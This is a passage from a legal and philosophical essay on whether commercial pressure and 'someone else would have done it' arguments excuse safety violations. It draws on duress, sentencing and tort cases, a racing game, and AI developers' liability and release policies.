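None of these judgments binds an American or English court deciding a case about an untested battery pack, but some of the reasoning still applies, particularly the distinction between obeying an order and going beyond it. Suppose a wartime government orders the battery company to deliver 10,000 untested packs by Friday and threatens to shoot its directors if they refuse. The company delivers 15,000 because the extra 5,000 will win customers from its rival. On the reasoning in *Flick*, the threat could excuse at most the first 10,000. On Hebert's reasoning, it might not excuse even those if the company had asked the government to set the Friday deadline.

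A company that makes the worse-replacement argument may have the same difficulty as the defendants in the Justice trial. If it says it rushed out its own packs because its rival's untested packs would start fires, it admits knowing that untested packs can be dangerous, which a prosecutor could use as evidence of recklessness.

These cases also differ greatly from the battery company's. The industrialists knowingly used forced labour and Erdemović deliberately shot people, but the company did not intend to burn anyone. The majority's refusal to weigh lives in *Erdemović* therefore does not require a civil jury to ignore the cost of eight weeks of testing.

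Schlegelberger's conviction does not mean that a careful company should leave a market full of careless ones either. He could keep his position only by taking part in persecution, but a battery manufacturer can test its packs properly, stay in business and take customers from a more dangerous rival, so it needs a defence only if it skips the tests.

Even Cassese's exception would not help a company that says its rival would have caused the same fire. The soldiers beside Erdemović were already aiming their rifles at the same people, while the rival's pack might never have reached the tenant's hallway. More importantly, Cassese required both a threat to life or limb and victims who would have died anyway. A soldier who willingly joined the firing squad and then said the others would have done the shooting without him would have had no defence under either opinion.

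## Commercial pressure at sentencing and in punitive damages

Suppose a court rejects necessity and duress and convicts the battery company and its chief executive of selling packs without the required test. Their lawyers can bring up the rival's launch date again at the sentencing hearing. There, the pressure only has to make the offence less serious or the offenders less blameworthy; it need not meet the conditions for a defence.

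Other kinds of pressure often reduce a sentence, as duress did in Erdemović's case, but commercial pressure has been much less likely to do so. American sentencing guidelines expressly excluded it as a mitigating factor for more than twenty years, and English judges usually treat cost-cutting as a reason for a heavier fine.

### The American rule on economic pressure

A federal judge in the United States starts from a range that the sentencing guidelines recommend for the offence and the offender's record. Until November 2025 the guidelines also listed "departures", approved reasons for going above or below that range. The departure for coercion, § 5K2.12, allowed a lower sentence for someone who had acted under "serious coercion, blackmail or duress" that fell short of a complete defence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) reprints it in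 full.

Section 5K2.12 was wider than duress as a defence. A threat of substantial damage to property or a natural emergency could be enough. The shopkeeper whom an arsonist forces to sell dangerous heaters has no defence, but could have asked for a shorter sentence under this section.

The battery company could not have done so, because the last sentence of § 5K2.12 said that "personal financial difficulties and economic pressures upon a trade or business" did not warrant a lower sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Coercion and Duress* (2001) states that the Commission had considered economic hardship before ruling it out. When Congress told the Commission to make lower sentences much rarer, the Commission included these pressures in a revised list of grounds that judges could never use for a departure (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2003). Judges could apply the same departure rules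 to companies where they were relevant.

The exclusion fits the purpose of departures, which the Commission meant for cases outside the "heartland" of an offence. Financial pressure is common in business crime, and if it had been grounds for a reduction, most companies that cut corners could have asked for one.

A company arguing that a worse competitor would have taken its place would have tried a different provision, § 5K2.11, which covered crimes committed to avoid "a perceived greater harm". It allowed a reduction only if the circumstances significantly reduced society's interest in punishing the conduct. The guideline's example was a mercy killing. Its counterexample was giving defence secrets to a hostile power out of disagreement with government policy. A manufacturer that broke a testing law because it distrusted its rival would probably have failed too, because other manufacturers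 also distrust their rivals and the court would still want to deter them.

### What the 2025 amendments left

In November 2025 the Commission removed nearly all departures from the manual, including § 5K2.12 and its exclusion of economic pressure. A judge can still sentence outside the recommended range by granting a "variance" under 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a), which requires judges to consider factors including the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and the need for deterrence. Judges have had much more freedom to do this since 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

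The U.S. Sentencing Commission described the change as "outcome neutral". Judges can grant a variance based on the same facts that would have supported a departure. That works for the shopkeeper, but it is less clear how it preserves a prohibition. Before the change, a judge who wanted to give a company credit for competitive pressure had to explain why the Commission's policy was wrong for that case. The manual no longer contains that policy, and the National Law Review notes that judges may also rely on "any other relevant factors".

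The company's lawyers can therefore ask for a variance, and no guideline requires the judge to refuse. The prosecutor can answer that the Commission did not consider the reasoning behind the deleted provisions outdated. The prosecutor's better argument is probably deterrence, which § 3553(a) requires the judge to consider. If companies under pressure from rivals are tempted to skip safety tests, lowering their penalties would weaken deterrence where it is most needed. Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* predicts that the amendments will have little effect on white-collar sentences in general.

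### Cutting costs in English safety cases

The leading English case is *R v F Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 1998. An electric shock had killed one of the company's workers. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) Ltd*, the company had twelve employees, an annual turnover of around £350,000 and a net profit of £30,000. It pleaded guilty to four health and safety offences, and the Crown Court fined it £48,000.

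Mr Justice Scott Baker used the appeal to set out what judges should consider in such cases. The Independent's *Friday Law report* (1998) records him saying that the law required the same standard of care whatever a company's size or financial strength. A small company without its own safety experts could ask the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, for help. An offence was worse if the company deliberately broke the rules for profit or ran a risk specifically to save money.

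The prosecution has to establish that a company put profit before safety. In *R v Friskies Petcare UK Ltd* (2000), a Court of Appeal case, a welder, Bryan Wilkins, had died from an electric shock while repairing a stirrer inside a metal silo at a cat-food factory. The company kept its other silos running during such repairs. The sentencing judge said this put profit before safety and fined the company £600,000.

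The prosecution had never made that allegation, as the regulator later confirmed in a letter. The Court of Appeal reduced the fine to £250,000, partly for this reason and partly because fines above £500,000 were mostly for major public disasters. The judges remarked that in many cases like this one, nobody consciously works out the cost of shutting down part of a factory, and people simply get on with the job without assessing the risk.

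A company that pleads competitive pressure in mitigation can therefore harm its own case. Friskies benefited because nobody had shown that it compared money with safety. If the battery company's chief executive explains that the board discussed the tests, calculated the lost orders and decided to ship, that explanation provides the proof that was missing in *Friskies*.

The Sentencing Council for England and Wales has since turned much of *Howe* into a procedure. Its guideline for health and safety offences applies to organisations sentenced from February 2016. The judge first assesses culpability and the risk of harm, and uses a table based on the company's turnover to find a starting point for the fine. The judge then adjusts that figure for aggravating and mitigating factors and checks it against the company's finances.

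Cost-cutting at the expense of safety is a listed aggravating factor. The guidance adds that offences committed to avoid costs "can undermine legitimate businesses", so a company that cites pressure from rivals as an excuse has also put pressure on any rival that was obeying the law.

Suppose the battery company has a turnover of £30 million. To meet its launch date, it keeps a charging room open after an employee reports that the ventilation has failed, and a fire burns a worker. Closing the room for repairs would have cost the company £150,000 in profit. Ignoring an employee's warning is an example of high culpability. If the judge places the harm in the second of four categories, the fine starts at £450,000, compared with £240,000 for medium culpability. The judge can then adjust it to between £220,000 and £1.2 million.

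The company might tell the judge about the £150,000 to show how hard it would have been to close the room. But under the guideline, judges should normally add any measurable economic benefit from the offence to the fine, so the same evidence could raise a £450,000 fine to £600,000. The Sentencing Council explains that offending should not be cheaper than taking proper precautions.

The replacement argument does not fit this procedure well either. As in the Science Museum case, the offence is creating a risk. If somebody was hurt, the judge asks whether the breach contributed more than minimally to the harm. A fire that might have happened at a rival's factory is irrelevant to that question.

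### Pressure to offend and inability to pay

In *Howe*, the Court of Appeal still cut the company's fine from £48,000 to £15,000. The company's small size did not excuse the unsafe wiring, but its limited means were relevant to the amount of the fine.

Inability to pay is a separate ground for mitigation from commercial pressure, but the two are easy to confuse because a company would produce the same accounts to support both. Pressure concerns why the company broke the law, while inability to pay concerns how the fine will affect it now. Suppose a company was close to bankruptcy when it skipped a safety check and has since had an excellent year. It can pay the full fine, even though it was under severe pressure at the time. A company that skipped the same check during a boom and has since lost its biggest customer may well pay less, despite having been under no unusual pressure.

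Courts have practical reasons for helping the second company, since a fine that uses up its cash could leave it unable to compensate the victim or repair its equipment. New Law Journal's *Sentencing* (2007) summarises *R v Clifton Steel Ltd*, in which the court warned that a fine should be large enough to encourage improvement but should not become counterproductive by adding to the company's financial difficulties. Under the current guideline, a judge may reduce a fine if the company has a small profit margin relative to its turnover, or if the fine would harm employees, customers or the local economy, but harm to shareholders and directors does not count in the same way.

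A company's weak finances may not protect it from a heavy fine. Scott Baker said that some offences are so serious that the defendant ought not to be in business, and the guideline accepts that a fine may close a company in some bad cases. For a very large company, low margins may matter less than turnover. Pump Court's *Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025) explains that, since June 2025, courts have been expected to go beyond the normal ranges when a company's turnover very greatly exceeds £50 million.

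The US federal sentencing guidelines likewise excluded economic pressure as a reason for a lower sentence, but a separate rule lets judges reduce a company's fine if the company cannot pay it even in instalments.

### Punitive damages and the Ford Pinto

The injured tenant may also ask a civil jury for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and deter others. Here too, evidence that the company was racing a rival can help the tenant more than the company.

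The best-known example involves the Ford Pinto, which later led to Ford's criminal trial in Indiana. In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Gray died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

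Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, to compete with small imports. In the appeal court's opinion, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, Tamura (1981) called the car "a rush project" in which styling came before engineering. Because of the styling, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision. In Ford's tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space would have cost $15.30 per car, less than 1% of the target price.

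Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and went ahead to save money. Ford argued that punitive damages required "malice", meaning an intention to injure someone. Tamura held that conscious disregard of probable injury was enough, and upheld the $3.5 million award. Ford therefore could not escape punitive damages by saying that it had only the ordinary commercial motive of selling a cheap car. Tamura also explained that compensation may not deter a manufacturer, because it might be more profitable to pay injured customers than to fix the defect.

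The decision seems to conflict with the Hand formula. Tamura criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A company could reasonably worry that a jury will punish it for making the comparison the formula requires. Ford had complained that almost any design decision involves some known risk.

But the Hand formula would probably not have helped Ford. If an injury like Grimshaw's is valued at the $2.5 million he received in compensation, Ford should have made the $15.30 fix if it would prevent one such injury for every 164,000 cars. This calculation leaves out deaths and less serious burns. A company that compared the costs carefully, counted strangers' injuries in full and found the fix too expensive would have a much better answer to the charge of conscious disregard. The battery company's executives could not give that answer if they discussed only the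 rival's launch date in their emails.

Since *Grimshaw*, California has made malice harder to prove by narrowing its definition and requiring clear and convincing evidence. Proof that managers knew of a danger and ignored it to beat a rival would still be among a plaintiff's most useful evidence.

### When the whole industry broke the law

Companies have had more success with the argument that everyone in their industry did the same thing. The clearest example is a British competition case about "cover pricing" in construction. A builder that did not want a job, but wanted to stay on the customer's list for future ones, would ask a competitor what price to quote in order to lose. The customer thought both bids were genuine.

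In 2009 the Office of Fair Trading, then the competition regulator, fined 103 construction businesses a total of £129.2 million. New Law Journal quotes the director of an industry group, who said that "everybody knows" the practice had been widespread and called the fines unfair.

On appeal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal (2011) reduced fines on six groups of companies from a total of nearly £42 million to about £4.4 million. Kier's fine fell from £17.9 million to £1.7 million. One of the tribunal's reasons was that cover pricing was long-standing in the industry and "widely regarded as legitimate".

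It is hard to say how much this reason contributed to the reduction, because the tribunal also found that the regulator had started from too high a percentage of turnover, used the wrong year's turnover and applied a minimum deterrent figure too mechanically. The tribunal still disapproved of cover pricing, which it called "certainly not an innocuous activity" and said could deceive customers about how much competition there was (Mondaq, *CAT has OFT running for cover*). The Centre for Competition Policy (2011) pointed out that the regulator had already given the industry several large discounts before the tribunal removed another 90%.

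Still, the tribunal counted industry practice as mitigation. Its wording suggests that it considered the builders' belief that they were doing nothing wrong, as well as the number of firms involved. Someone who follows a custom that seems legitimate is less blameworthy than someone who knowingly breaks the law because others do. The battery company could use this argument if the whole industry had honestly misunderstood the testing law. The argument would be much weaker if the company's engineers had warned that the packs might overheat.

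Other courts have been less sympathetic. In 2015 Mr Justice Cooke sentenced Hayes, a trader convicted over LIBOR, to fourteen years in prison and told him that it was no excuse that others were doing the same. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to eleven years, and the UK Supreme Court later found the conviction unsafe. Hayes was an individual convicted of dishonesty, so his case is weak evidence of how a court would fine a company that had followed an accepted practice.

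*Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958) is closer to the position of a company with careless rivals, although it concerned orders to stop illegal conduct rather than fines. The commission had ordered two makers of car parts to stop giving some customers illegal discounts. The companies wanted the courts to postpone the orders until the commission had issued similar ones against their competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, holding that the commission could normally decide whether to deal with an industry all at once or one company at a time, even if the first company to obey would lose business to the others.

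## Why courts refuse the defence and leave exceptions to legislatures

The companies in *Moog* had a fair complaint, because customers lost to a rival may never come back. Courts accept that defendants in negligence and criminal cases may suffer similar losses. Judges and scholars have defended this by arguing that a court cannot know what rivals would have done, that an injured person's rights do not depend on rivals' conduct, that the defence would excuse a whole industry at once, and that elected bodies should decide how much safety to trade for economic activity. The first argument is the easiest for a judge to make, and probably the weakest.

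### Predicting what a rival would have done

A company chooses which market forecasts to commission, and its rivals are usually not in court to contradict it. The rivals may also have been reacting to the company's plans, for example by skipping their tests only after hearing that the company would skip its own.

The worse-replacement argument requires even more guesswork. British politicians have defended selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen by saying that the sales give Britain influence, which it uses to protect civilians. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, describes three possible results if Britain stopped. Another country might supply similar weapons and gain similar influence. The Saudis might fight on without a replacement supplier, leaving no outsider able to restrain them. Or they might be unable to fight as brutally as before, in which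 case the British sales were making the war worse. A court would need evidence about Saudi stockpiles and the intentions of several governments to choose between these. Christensen concluded that Britain had not plausibly done enough good with its influence to offset the harm.

But courts often make difficult predictions. Mr Justice Aikens decided where the Iraqi government would have put ten airliners, and judges who award lost profits have to estimate what customers would have bought. If uncertainty were the only problem, courts could require defendants to prove what their rivals would have done and excuse the few that could. Yet Ames, the seller of the untested valve, should still lose even though it had emails proving that the factory would have bought an identical one from Birch.

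### What the company owed the tenant

A better reason is that both companies owed the tenant reasonable care, and the rival's carelessness did not release the company from its own duty.

The tenant's rights do already depend on other people's interests, as the company might point out, since under the Hand formula a person injured by a risk that was too expensive to remove gets nothing. But the formula only determines how much care the tenant could demand, and a company that makes the replacement argument has given less care than that and wants to be excused anyway. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that courts may sometimes refuse compensation to avoid suppressing an activity that benefits many people, but that it is harder to justify making someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Ramakrishnan was discussing the cost of gathering evidence against AI developers, but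 the point applies at least as well to losing the claim altogether.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that only results matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover held that view, and he took the replacement argument more seriously than most judges do. His essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the country should not do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber attendant at Belsen could say the same thing. He thought the argument was very hard to refute, though most people would dismiss it coming from them.

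Glover separates the argument that someone else would have done it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. They begin to doubt whether this is right, so when they return a week later and find each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. This is a good answer to a mining company that calls its share of global warming negligible, but not to the scientist who says someone else would take the job, because refusing it would leave the amount of research unchanged.

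Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much either. The scientist's full policy is to take such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. If every scientist followed that policy, there would be no more chemical weapons than before.

Glover thought side effects were a more promising answer. A scientist who refuses a job can look for useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have cared whether their work was useful. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues. Some effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, a small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, so it loses more. But an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might have no side effects to point to. Glover concluded that we should then accept the "someone else would have done it" argument, because people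 who keep their hands clean may do so at someone else's expense.

In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen replies to the argument that another country would have made the sale, while still judging sales by their results. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen answers that an extra seller can lower the price, which lets an oppressive government afford more weapons. He also argues that a sale can express something that harms the victims, and that when several countries sell, these harms add up rather than replace one another.

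Christensen also distinguishes what turned out to be true from what the seller had reason to believe. An official who approves a sale without checking whether other suppliers exist acts wrongly, even if there were many. The same largely applies to a company that first considers its rival's product when preparing for trial.

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, objected to considering only the effects of one's own act. Petersson (2004) explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit relied mainly on cases in which several people's acts together are more than enough to cause harm. Each person can say that their own act made no difference, although the acts together plainly did. Parfit's objection applies well to two fires that merge, but less well to the chemist, because the other applicants have not done anything yet.

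Fairness may be a better objection in business than in Glover's examples. He thought it unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip an election that one's party will win anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, points out that people who care about fairness may think everyone should do their part even when nobody else has to do more. A court need not settle that question in the battery company's case, because a manufacturer that skips its tests makes it harder for any rival that does them to compete, much as the person who stops pushing the car makes the others push harder.

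Glover ends by suggesting that when the argument succeeds, it may be better not to say so publicly. He was answering the worry that many people would misuse his reasoning to favour their own interests. A court cannot keep its reasons secret, because lawyers for later defendants will read them. So a judge could agree with Glover about the obscure scientist and still refuse to recognise a legal defence, because a published acquittal has side effects that a private decision does not.

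### When every competitor has the same excuse

Companies in a competitive industry put pressure on each other, so if that pressure were a defence, each company's carelessness would help to excuse the next one's. The defence would also be open to every company in the industry, but that alone is not a decisive objection. Self-defence is open to anyone who is attacked, and it is not generally considered too wide for that reason.

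In a simple game, two firms each choose whether to take care or race to market. If both take care, each earns 30. If only one races, it earns 50 and its careful rival earns 10. If both race, each earns 20. The table gives one firm's earnings under three legal rules.

| Rule | If the rival takes care | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Care earns 30, racing earns 50 | Care earns 10, racing earns 20 |
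| Expected liability of 25 for racing | Care earns 30, racing earns 25 | Care earns 10, racing loses 5 |
| The same liability, excused if both race | Care earns 30, racing earns 25 | Care earns 10, racing earns 20 |

Without liability, each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore race and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 30 each if both had taken care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

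An expected liability of 25, such as a 25% chance of having to pay 100, reverses this. Each firm now does better by taking care, whatever its rival does, and both earn 30. So liability can leave even the defendants better off, as long as it applies to both of them. Any expected liability above 20 would be enough here, because a firm can gain at most 20 by racing.

Under the last rule, a court excuses a firm if its rival raced too. Each firm will then do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is taking care or racing. Both may race simply because each expected the other to, and neither pays for the harm. In this game, the excuse brings back the problem that liability had solved.

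### Rivals that the court cannot reach

Now suppose only one firm can be sued, because the other is in a country whose courts will not hold it liable. The firm that can be sued takes care, since it would lose 5 by racing. Its rival races and earns 50, while the careful firm earns only 10.

The careful firm's hardship is real, but excusing the firm would not stop its rival from causing harm. Suppose each racing firm causes expected harm of 25 to other people. If both firms race, they earn 40 between them and cause 50 of harm. If only the rival races, they earn 60 between them and cause 25 of harm. Excusing the careful firm would raise its earnings from 10 to 20 but add 25 of harm to people outside the industry.

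The result assumes that a lone racer causes no more harm than it would if both firms raced. If it took all the careful firm's customers and caused 50 of harm by itself, liability would have prevented nothing. A court could still say that the careful firm should not injure people, but it could not claim to have made them safer overall.

A government can sometimes close this gap where a court cannot. If it bans imports of untested battery packs, a foreign manufacturer has to test its packs or stop selling there. An import ban is less effective against products that can cause harm without being sold in the country, such as software used to launch cyberattacks from abroad.

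### Damages too large to pay

A firm that a court can reach may still not have enough money to pay the damages. If the firm in the game has a 25% chance of owing 100 but could pay only 60, its expected liability is 15 instead of 25. Racing against a careful rival then earns it 35, more than the 30 it would earn by taking care. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof", because a bigger judgment would cost it nothing more.

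Ramakrishnan discusses this problem for companies developing powerful AI, which could cause more damage than any developer can pay for. In one example, a developer with assets of $5 billion can choose between three safety programmes, and an accident would cost $200 billion.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
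| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the basic programme is cheapest for the developer. The basic programme would cost the developer $60 million, including its expected payment, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

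Negligence can do better because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable, it would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million cost of choosing the basic programme and risking a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On these figures the incentive would be too small, because avoiding liability that way would cost $200 million, far more than the $60 million alternative. Executives may fear bankruptcy more than this calculation assumes, but Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that developers need regulation before anything goes wrong.

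Friedman (2025) suggests in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if one company caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other frontier AI developers should have to pay the remainder. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use their computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modelled on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Similarly, the Price-Anderson Act can require American nuclear operators to contribute after an accident at another operator's reactor, but it also caps their liability.

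Shared liability would help victims, who would receive 100 instead of 60 in the game. Its effect on racing is less direct. The racing firm would still pay only what it has, so racing against a careful rival would still earn it 35. But the careful firm would now have a 25% chance of owing the missing 40, which would reduce its earnings from 10 to nothing. It would therefore have good reason to share its safety technology with its rival or pay the rival to slow down. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, expects companies to monitor each other and cooperate for this reason.

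But the careful firm already had a reason to do this, since it was losing 20 when its rival raced. If that loss did not produce a deal, a loss of 30 might not either, particularly if the firms feared a deal would break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful, but suggests that the statute exempt them to remove any doubt. Shared liability also has no effect on a rival that no court can hold liable.

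Companies might also take more risks if others were going to pay. Friedman's main answer is to require the company at fault to spend all its own money first. He hesitates, because bankrupting a developer might interrupt important safety research or let less scrupulous companies buy its assets. This is a version of the worse-replacement argument, and it would favour the company that had just caused the catastrophe. His alternatives include starting the industry's payments at a fixed amount and treating them as loans that the company at fault must repay.

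### Why judges leave the question to elected bodies

A court could not set up a scheme like Friedman's, because that would mean making companies pay for an accident they had no part in. More generally, a court decides only the case before it. The judge in the tenant's case hears from two parties about one fire and cannot order the rival to start testing, while a legislature can hear from the whole industry and make every manufacturer test from the same date.

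The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this division of work in *U.S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), a criminal price-fixing case. In the 1930s, independent refiners in the Midwest often had to sell surplus "distress" gasoline at very low prices. The major oil companies organised a programme to buy it, assigning particular refiners to particular buyers, and prices rose. The companies said they had only removed a competitive evil. Justice Douglas replied that Congress had not allowed the "age-old cry of ruinous competition" as a defence to price-fixing, for the oil industry or any other, and that any change to the rule would have to come from Congress.

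Douglas also thought that judges would be bad at deciding whether competition had become ruinous, because they would have to decide what a reasonable price was. Business conditions change, so a price that was reasonable at trial might soon be unreasonable, and no official would be supervising it.

Congress had created a way to get such programmes approved under the National Industrial Recovery Act, but the companies had not obtained approval. They said that federal officials knew about the programme. Douglas answered that this would not have protected them even if officials had "winked at" it, because only the procedure Congress had chosen could give immunity. The Act also expired in June 1935, and the buying continued well into 1936.

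*Socony-Vacuum* is an imperfect precedent for the battery company. The Sherman Act, the antitrust statute in the case, exists to protect competition, so an excuse based on too much competition would contradict its purpose. A testing law has a different purpose. Judges also created most of negligence law, so they can hardly say that only a legislature may change it. If courts leave a question to legislators, the legislators may take a long time to answer it and may listen mainly to the companies that want an exemption.

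The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar answer in a case that did concern safety, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price. In its defence, as reproduced by FindLaw, the society said that pressure to offer the lowest price would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Court held the ban unlawful, and Justice Stevens wrote that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

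A company cannot plead competitive pressure when somebody is hurt, and it may break the law if it agrees with its rivals to reduce that pressure. Courts treat an agreement on a testing standard much more leniently than a ban on price competition, but companies that want to delay their products together would be wise to ask for legislation first.

### Where lawmakers and governments let competition count

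Congress has sometimes made competition a defence by statute. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts price discrimination, the practice of charging competing customers different prices for the same goods. Under section 2(b), in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, a seller can defend a lower price by showing that it acted "in good faith to meet an equally low price of a competitor".

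Standard Oil relied on this after selling gasoline to four large customers in Detroit for 1½ cents a gallon less than it charged many small service stations. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had a complete defence if it had cut its price in good faith to keep those customers, even if the discount injured competition. The Robinson-Patman Primer's *Defenses* says that good faith depends on how a prudent business person would respond to what they reasonably believe is "competitive necessity".

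Congress gave sellers a narrow defence for matching a rival's price. The seller may not beat that price, the price must be lawful, and the seller needs a reason to believe that the rival actually offered it, which is easier to show than what a rival would have done. Those harmed are other businesses that pay more for gasoline. A battery company that skips a required safety test might want a similar defence, but it is matching conduct that is itself illegal, and the people harmed may be badly burned.

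Competition plays a different role in workplace safety law. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, federal standards for toxic substances must protect workers "to the extent feasible". A standard must be one the industry can achieve and afford. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that regulators did not also have to show that a standard's benefits exceeded its costs.

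Feasibility protects the industry rather than each company in it. In a 1974 case about asbestos, a federal appeals court in Washington said that a standard could be feasible even if it drove some employers out of business, especially those that had fallen behind the others on safety. But regulators could consider whether the whole industry would lose out to imports or substitute products. The battery company's own bankruptcy would therefore not matter much. If every American manufacturer would fail, the regulator might set a weaker standard or allow more time. It would decide before anyone was hurt, and its decision would also apply to the careful company's rivals.

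The government contractor defence also excuses some companies for a dangerous design, although competition is not one of its conditions. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 when his helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, saying that Boyle could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if:

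- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Justice Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. He added that contractors facing liability would raise their prices or refuse to build the design. A company that chose a dangerous design to beat a rival, without telling the government about the danger, would not meet these conditions.

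In *Boyle*, judges created an exception themselves instead of leaving it to the legislature. No statute contained this defence, and Justice Brennan complained in dissent that contractors had lobbied Congress for one without success. The majority did defer to elected government in a weaker sense, because the defence applies only if officials considered and approved the design.

Governments can also take competitive pressure into account by deciding not to prosecute. When Congress banned foreign bribery in 1977, American companies complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes. In 1988 Congress kept the ban but asked the president to negotiate an international agreement, and in 1997 the United States and 33 other countries signed a convention aimed at making those rivals subject to prosecution too.

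In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, with exceptions, and to revise its guidelines. The White House said that the Act barred American companies from practices common among their international competitors. In the new guidelines, issued that June, the department told prosecutors to consider whether a bribe had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, and not to focus on routine business practices abroad.

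The pause did not change the statute or create a defence. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that paid a bribe during the pause could still face trial under a later administration. It could not defend itself by arguing that its foreign rivals also paid bribes.

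## How racing arguments appear in AI company policy and in lawsuits

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also complain that rivals abroad will carry on if they hold back. They have used all three of the competitors' arguments to explain why they build and release such models. Any of the three is a racing argument when used this way. Developers make these arguments mostly in policies, essays and emails, but in the best-known lawsuits the plaintiffs have brought up a developer's rivals.

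### What developers say about their rivals

In May 2015, a few months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman was making the replacement argument, that AI would arrive whatever he did. He also hinted at the worse-replacement argument, since he evidently expected Google to handle AI less well.

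OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is the worse-replacement argument with a hostile state in place of the careless rival. But Amodei also called building AI too fast reckless and said that commercial incentives could make the risks worse.

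*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as a problem for every company and country. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, and did not offer the pressure as an excuse.

A company can easily exaggerate the pressure from its rivals. This statement came from people at several competing companies, so it is better evidence that the pressure is real, but it doesn't show how much any one company would lose by slowing down.

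### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers risks of "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.

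The company measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's newer model does not change the rating. The rival matters when OpenAI decides how strong the safeguards must be. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier AI developer has built or released a system with High capability (or the more dangerous "Critical" level) without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own, but only if:

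- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

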